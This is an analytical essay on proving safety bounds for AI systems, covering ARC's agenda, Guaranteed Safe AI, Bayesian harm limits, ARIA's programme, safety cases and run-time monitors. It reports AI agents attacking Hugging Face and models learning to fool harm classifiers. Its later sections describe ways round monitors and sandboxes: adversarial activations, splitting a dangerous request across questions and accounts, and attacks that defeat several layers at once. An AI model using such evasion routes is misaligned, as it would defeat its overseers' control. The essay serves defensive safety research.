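An estimate of the probability of catastrophe can offer much more than testing, but it still isn't a worst-case guarantee. If N inputs are equally likely, the probability must be below 1/N to rule out a catastrophe on every input. For full-length GPT-2 texts, that threshold would be about 10⁻⁴⁸¹⁴. At that scale, missing one dependence would matter, whereas a relative error of 30% hardly would.

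ARC replaces premise 2 of the conditional bound with a default assumption about the gap between a network and its description. Presuming that the thousand neglected directions are independent gives a typical shift of 0.32, and accounting for their small correlations raises it to 1.05. Both estimates are reasonable given the structure known at the time, but neither limits what an attacker could do.

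### Objections and ARC's plans

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) presents on its website a sequence of posts by David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher, about ARC's overall vision and the obstacles it faces. *A Mike's-Eye View* replies mainly that the sequence predates much of the recent progress and so doesn't reflect a lot of what ARC now considers central. It doesn't claim that the obstacles are gone, and it describes several unsolved problems itself.

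Real inputs don't come from a formula. Nobody can work out from a model's weights how often people ask for help with homework, so someone has to measure it. This seems to break the rule against generalising from samples. *A Mike's-Eye View* replies that the rule exists because training has optimised the model's weights to look good to people, and possibly to fool them, whereas nothing has optimised the world in this way. Researchers can therefore use samples to learn about the inputs, as long as their analysis of the model stays mechanistic.

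Suppose the inputs are Gaussian with a known variance and an unknown mean. An estimator can infer the mean from samples of the inputs, then use the weights to calculate the model's average output. This is more accurate than running the model on the same samples. The distribution of prompts to a chatbot is far more complicated, and ARC has spent very little time on such cases.

Obfuscation in the finished weights could also make any efficient analysis of them fail. ARC hopes to avoid this problem by monitoring training and recording each piece of structure as it enters the weights, before anything can hide it.

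An estimator also needs a precise definition of a catastrophe. ARC's simplest proposal is a detector built from other AI systems that inspect the model's output, but a model cleverer than the detector might fool it. ARC therefore proposed mechanistic anomaly detection, which would explain why the detector normally finds nothing wrong and then flag any input where it finds nothing wrong for a different reason. For example, cameras guarding a diamond normally show it because it is there, but a thief could produce the same picture for a different reason by putting a photograph in front of them. According to *A Mike's-Eye View*, nobody has yet turned this idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and work on it is mostly on hold.

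Christiano returned to ARC as executive director in 2026 and plans to spend his first six months mainly on this agenda, which he describes as two bets. The first is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that finding an explanation for a network's behaviour is not much harder than training the network, to which he gives less than even odds. He puts ARC's chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI systems broadly surpass humans at about 10%. If the programme is going to fail, he thinks there is a good chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months.

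## What would a proved bound say about the safety of a deployed system?

Suppose one of these programmes succeeds, and someone proves that a language model's risk score never exceeds 0.1 on any input in a stated set. The theorem limits a number that a network computes, but a developer or regulator wants to know whether the deployed system will hurt people. That conclusion needs at least three more premises:

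- **Coverage.** The inputs in deployment belong to the stated set.
- **Specification.** An output with a score of at most 0.1 causes no serious harm.
- **Surroundings.** The sensors, software, hardware and people around the network behave as the argument assumes.

The chance of harm on a request is at most the sum of the chances that each premise fails, even if the failures are related. If those chances are one in 10,000, one in 100,000 and one in a million, the total is about one in 9,000. The proof removes a fourth term, the chance that the network itself fails, but does not reduce the other three.

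Parts of the system outside the aircraft networks can fail. If a faulty sensor reports that an intruder is 60,000 feet away when it is 5,000 feet away, the network still meets its specification for distant intruders, but that specification doesn't apply to the actual situation.

The specification premise is even harder to satisfy for a chatbot. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, consider a rule that a chatbot must never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on many facts about the world, so a formal definition of harm would need a very detailed world model. The rule could instead forbid advice that the chatbot believes is harmful, but checking that would require reliably reading the chatbot's beliefs from its network, which brings back the problem of finding a description that fits the network.

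Developers can use a measurable proxy for harm, but proxies tend to fail when a system optimises for them (Goodhart's law). Suppose a classifier catches 99% of the harmful answers that a model writes today. If training then rewards the model for low harm scores from the classifier, the model may learn to write the kinds of harmful answer that the classifier misses. A proof that the score stays low on every input would still be valid, but it would not show that the answers are harmless.

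### Checking the plan instead of the planner

Dalrymple and colleagues propose Guaranteed Safe AI, a family of methods that makes most of these premises explicit. It has three components, each of which can be weak or strong.

| Component | What it provides | A weak version | A strong version |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | Predictions of what each output would cause | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect | A model with a proof that it correctly simplifies the laws of physics |
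| Safety specification | A mathematical statement of which effects are acceptable | The intuitions of a group of human judges | Hand-written formal rules that cover safety comprehensively |
| Verifier | Evidence that the system meets the specification in the world model | Improvised tests | A sound limit on the probability of failure, with a proof that people can read |

The verifier can check a proposed action without proving anything about the network that proposed it. Suppose a network controls the gates of a reservoir, where the water is 8 metres deep and has to stay between 5 and 10. According to the world model, rain and rivers add between 0 and 1 metre a day. The network proposes to release 0.5 metres a day for three days. The depth will then be at most

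8 + 3 · (1 − 0.5) = 9.5 metres,

and at least 8 − 3 · 0.5 = 6.5 metres, so the verifier approves the plan. It would reject the same plan for five days, because the water could reach 10.5 metres.

This proof doesn't use the network's weights, so the hardness results for large networks are no obstacle. If the world model is right, the approved plan will keep the water within its limits even if the network contains a backdoor that no efficient test can detect. The conditional bound now depends on a premise about the reservoir instead of one about the gap between a network and its description, and no proof can settle whether the inflow will stay below 1 metre a day.

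Dalrymple and colleagues think a world model may often be easier to understand than a capable network. For example, the rules of chess are much simpler than a program that plays chess well. They also suggest approving plans for short periods, so that a verifier has less of the future to check. This is why the three-day plan passes.

The approach suits outputs whose effects someone can model, such as a release schedule. The effects of a paragraph of advice are harder to model because they depend on what its readers do. Dalrymple and colleagues would avoid predicting people exactly by giving the world model a set of possible behaviours for each person and requiring the plan to be safe under every behaviour in the set. But if the set includes everything a reader might do with an answer, hardly any useful answer would meet this requirement.

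A world model can also have a small chance of being wrong at each step. If that chance is at most ε, given that the model has been right so far, then a plan that provably meets its specification for n steps in the model does so in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Over 1,000 steps, this lower bound is only 37% if ε is one in a thousand, but 99.9% if ε is one in a million.

Another option is to replace the network with ordinary code. The talk *Provably Safe AI* describes a tool that analyzes a trained network and writes the algorithm it finds as a Python program. In a toy example, the speaker's team proved in Dafny, a language for verified programs, that the program adds any numbers correctly. The proof covers the deployed system only if developers deploy the program instead of the network.

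### Bayesian bounds on harm

The reservoir has a single world model. A Bayesian method instead keeps many candidate theories of the world, gives each a starting weight (its prior) and updates the weights as data arrive. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, proves limits on the probability of harm without identifying the true theory.

Let P(i) be the prior of theory i, P(i | data) its current weight, and hᵢ the probability of harm it predicts for a proposed action. An asterisk marks the true theory. When the data come from the true theory, the expected value of 1/P(* | data) never rises. It therefore has a probability of at most δ of ever reaching 1/δ times its starting value. So with probability at least 1 − δ, the weight of the true theory never falls below δ·P(*), and the true probability of harm satisfies

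h* ≤ P(* | data) · h* / (δ · P(*)) ≤ the largest value of P(i | data) · hᵢ / (δ · P(*)) over all theories i.

The last step holds because the true theory is one of the candidates.

Suppose two theories remain. Theory A has a weight of 0.98 and predicts harm with probability one in a million, and theory B has a weight of 0.02 and predicts one in a thousand. If the true theory had a prior P(*) of 0.1 and δ is 0.01, the limit is 0.02 · 0.001/0.001, or 2%, which is 20 times the risk theory B predicts. A second result in the paper uses the set of theories whose current weight meets a cutoff. If the cutoff is below δ·P(*), then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory never leaves the set. The true risk is then no higher than the worst prediction in the set, which here is one in a thousand.

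Both results depend on the prior probability of the true theory, which nobody knows. If it were one in a million instead of 0.1, the first limit would be 2,000, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1. If the true theory isn't among the candidates, neither result gives a limit. For example, a method that considers a thousand theories of how a drug affects the heart gives no protection against liver damage if none of the theories allows for it.

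Exact Bayesian calculations are usually infeasible, so Dalrymple and colleagues suggest training neural networks to approximate the weights of the theories. They expect the approximation to improve with more computation. But a guarantee would then need a bound on those networks' error.

### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has put £59 million into this approach. Its programme, Safeguarded AI, began in 2024 under David Dalrymple and is due to finish at the end of 2027. It originally aimed to show that AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build a consensus that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies its outputs.

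The programme has since changed direction. In November 2025 ARIA cancelled an £18 million project to develop specialised machine learning for the gatekeeper. Dalrymple explained in an interview, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), that general AI models were improving so fast that he expected them to gain many of the necessary abilities anyway. ARIA then dropped a planned second round of funding for physical applications, such as energy networks, and moved its focus to cybersecurity. Nora Ammann succeeded Dalrymple as director. In the programme's May 2026 thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, she adds that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely.

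By December 2026, ARIA was funding eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million, according to its *Safeguarded AI*. Their targets range from software that contains AI agents to code on millions of Android devices. AI systems help to write the software and the proofs, and a small trusted program checks the proofs, so nobody has to trust the network, as in the reservoir example. Ammann cites a good precedent from before modern AI, an American military programme in which verified software, including the seL4 operating-system kernel, withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, one of them a helicopter with people on board.

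In its call for proposals, ARIA asks for proofs under clearly stated assumptions about what an attacker can do, and a separate team will still attack each verified system. Ammann expects that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, trust will come to depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people still have to check.

ARIA attributes the change to the speed of AI progress and the politics of a gatekeeper, not to a failure of the mathematics. But the programme will now produce less evidence about whether a gatekeeper could work for a power grid or a clinical trial.

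### Objections and replies

The most basic objection is that nobody can build a good enough world model. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* argues that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules. Even with such rules, it adds, software could hardly get models and data on starting conditions that were accurate enough to derive strong guarantees. Dalrymple and colleagues accept part of this, noting that even a perfect theory of physics wouldn't reveal whether a molecule is toxic, because that depends on facts about human cells.

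They have three replies. First, a world model can include its own uncertainty, so the guarantee gets weaker where knowledge is poor. Second, if an AI system can reliably carry out complicated dangerous plans, the world it acts in must be predictable enough to model. Third, every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit.

The first and third replies are sound, though they support a weaker guarantee than the name "guaranteed safe" suggests. The second is less convincing because a verifier has to rule out every harmful plan, including those that work for reasons nobody understands, while an attacker needs to predict the effects of only one working plan.

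Dalrymple and colleagues propose DNA synthesis machines that provably can't make certain pathogens. If "certain pathogens" means a fixed list of sequences, the proof is about software that compares sequences and needs no biology. If the machine must refuse every sequence that could harm people, the world model has to predict what an unfamiliar sequence does in the body. The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* says that this kind of proposal would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Both have a point, because a proof for the fixed list is feasible but leaves out new pathogens, while a proof covering every harmful sequence is far out of reach.

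Critics can also object that nobody knows how to specify harm. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that most other approaches to AI safety need a formal statement of what the system should do too, and that a whole system can be easier to specify than its parts. For example, nobody can write a formula for what a pedestrian looks like in a camera image, but "the car doesn't hit anything" can be stated in terms of positions and speeds. This works for vehicles because the harm is physical, but it helps much less with deception or bad advice.

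Proving even simple properties of ordinary software has taken experts a great deal of work. Advocates expect AI to do most of this work, and recent events support this reply more than the others, since ARIA changed its plans because AI was improving faster than it had expected. The remaining objection is commercial. *Formal Verification is Overrated* welcomes verified software but argues that using it instead of general AI would be uncompetitive. *Provably Safe AI* would change the competition by making it illegal to release artificial general intelligence without quantitative safety bounds, much as it is illegal to sell drugs without them.

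### A conditional bound in a safety case

In practice, a proof would probably form part of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, trace the idea to safety-critical industries. Anthropic has published sketches of safety cases for AI. It thinks a mathematical guarantee of real-world safety is probably infeasible, but would ideally like a safety case to conclude with a limit on the probability of catastrophe. *Safety Cases* (2024) lays out the argument as a diagram of linked claims. Developers can give each claim a probability and combine these probabilities to estimate the total risk.

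In this diagram, a conditional bound and its condition would be separate claims. Suppose a developer proves that if an assistant's activations at the end of a prompt lie in a region R, then ten directions predict, to within 0.01, the risk score of any answer the model could write, and the prediction is at most 0.09. A program can check whether a given prompt meets this condition before the model starts its answer, even though it may be infeasible to prove that every prompt does. If the prompt fails the check, a fallback takes over, for instance by refusing the request or passing it to a person.

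Dalrymple and colleagues propose this kind of monitoring for the world model, with a backup system that takes over when observations contradict it. If the check were applied to the description of a network, a computer would test the condition on each input as it arrives, so the condition would not have to be established for all inputs in advance. The check could also be very fast. With a box around the activations in each of GPT-2's 12 layers, the monitor would compare 9,216 numbers per token with their upper and lower limits, whereas running the model takes roughly 100 million multiplications per token.

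The bound has to concern something the developer can't yet measure, such as answers the assistant hasn't written or what a vehicle's controller will do in the next ten seconds. Once the assistant has written an answer, the developer can run the scorer on it and doesn't need a theorem.

The size of R will probably be the main practical difficulty. If one prompt in a thousand falls outside R, a service with a billion requests a day would use its fallback a million times a day. Enlarging R would reduce this number but loosen the bound, perhaps as sharply as it did for Ladner and Althoff's GPT-2 autoencoder.

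The fallback needs its own safety argument. A chatbot can fall back on refusing, but a car can't safely switch off its controller on a motorway. At 30 metres per second, a car that brakes at 6 metres per second squared needs 75 metres to stop, and it travels another 3 metres if the monitor takes a tenth of a second to respond. The monitor therefore has to start responding while at least 78 metres of clear road remain. For systems like this, Ammann describes certifying the main controller, the monitor and the backup controller together.

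### What a run-time check can miss

A monitor that tracks only the variables in the description can miss changes in the directions the description neglects. In the earlier example with 1,000 neglected directions, a monitor that checked only the retained variable at the earlier layer would pass the attacker's input, even though that input changes the variable by 400 at a later layer. The region R therefore has to limit the neglected directions too, and the monitor has to measure them.

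A worst-case bound over R holds for every activation in R, so an attacker gains nothing by finding unusual ones there. A probabilistic bound allows exceptions, and the monitor will pass any that an attacker finds inside R. A region that only encloses the activations seen in testing has the same weakness, since nobody has proved anything about the points between them. ARC's mechanistic anomaly detection is meant to catch inputs like these, but it is not yet a working method.

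Even with a perfect monitor and a strict bound, harm can build up over many requests. Someone might split a dangerous procedure into 20 questions whose answers each score below 0.1. A specification for single answers doesn't cover this, and one for whole conversations wouldn't help if the person used 20 accounts.

The certificate also applies to only one particular set of weights. If the developer fine-tunes the model or rounds its weights to save memory, the monitor may still report that everything is within R, but the theorem was proved for the original network. Ammann makes the more general point that someone who didn't produce a proof needs good reason to believe it concerns the system in front of them. Attackers can also exploit what the mathematics leaves out. Dalrymple and colleagues mention formally verified systems that attackers broke into through physical properties of the hardware.

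### What developers ask of safety cases now

OpenAI's published plans for safety cases rely mainly on training, containment and monitoring. On 29 September 2026, two months after its agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, OpenAI published guidelines for reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful actions. The guidelines don't cover deployment. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that the company called safety cases "an aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

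They recommend that developers remove training tasks that reward cheating, track whether models recognise when they are being tested, and keep records that agents can't alter. They also recommend a live monitor that detects nearly all misaligned actions, alerts a person and automatically pauses the run. This has the same structure as the monitor and fallback above, except that the monitor's reliability has to be established by testing.

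OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that safety cases had become one of the company's new internal processes by November. A model has to pass a safety review before each new stage, and OpenAI thinks the most advanced models should train without live internet access. The company uses several layers of protection so that it doesn't depend on any one of them. A monitor and a sandbox (an isolated computing environment) that each fail against one attack in 100 will both fail against one in 10,000 if their failures are independent, but against one in 100 if the same attacks defeat both. A safety case that multiplies the two failure rates therefore needs evidence that the failures are independent, which is hard to get when the attacker is a capable model that can look for a way past both.

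On 30 November OpenAI proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities until developers show that their safeguards are sufficient. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), the first threshold would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. The common benchmarks would include perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text on average. Perplexity may help to track capability, but an average can't show that a monitor will notice a rare dangerous action.

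Formal proof could contribute to containment sooner than to monitoring. A sandbox is ordinary software, and people can write down a specification for it, such as "no program inside can send data to the internet". ARIA is already funding work on verified containment for AI agents. Such a proof would hold for any network inside the sandbox, as long as its assumptions, including those about the hardware, are true. It would not cover the harm a model could do with the access that people deliberately give it.
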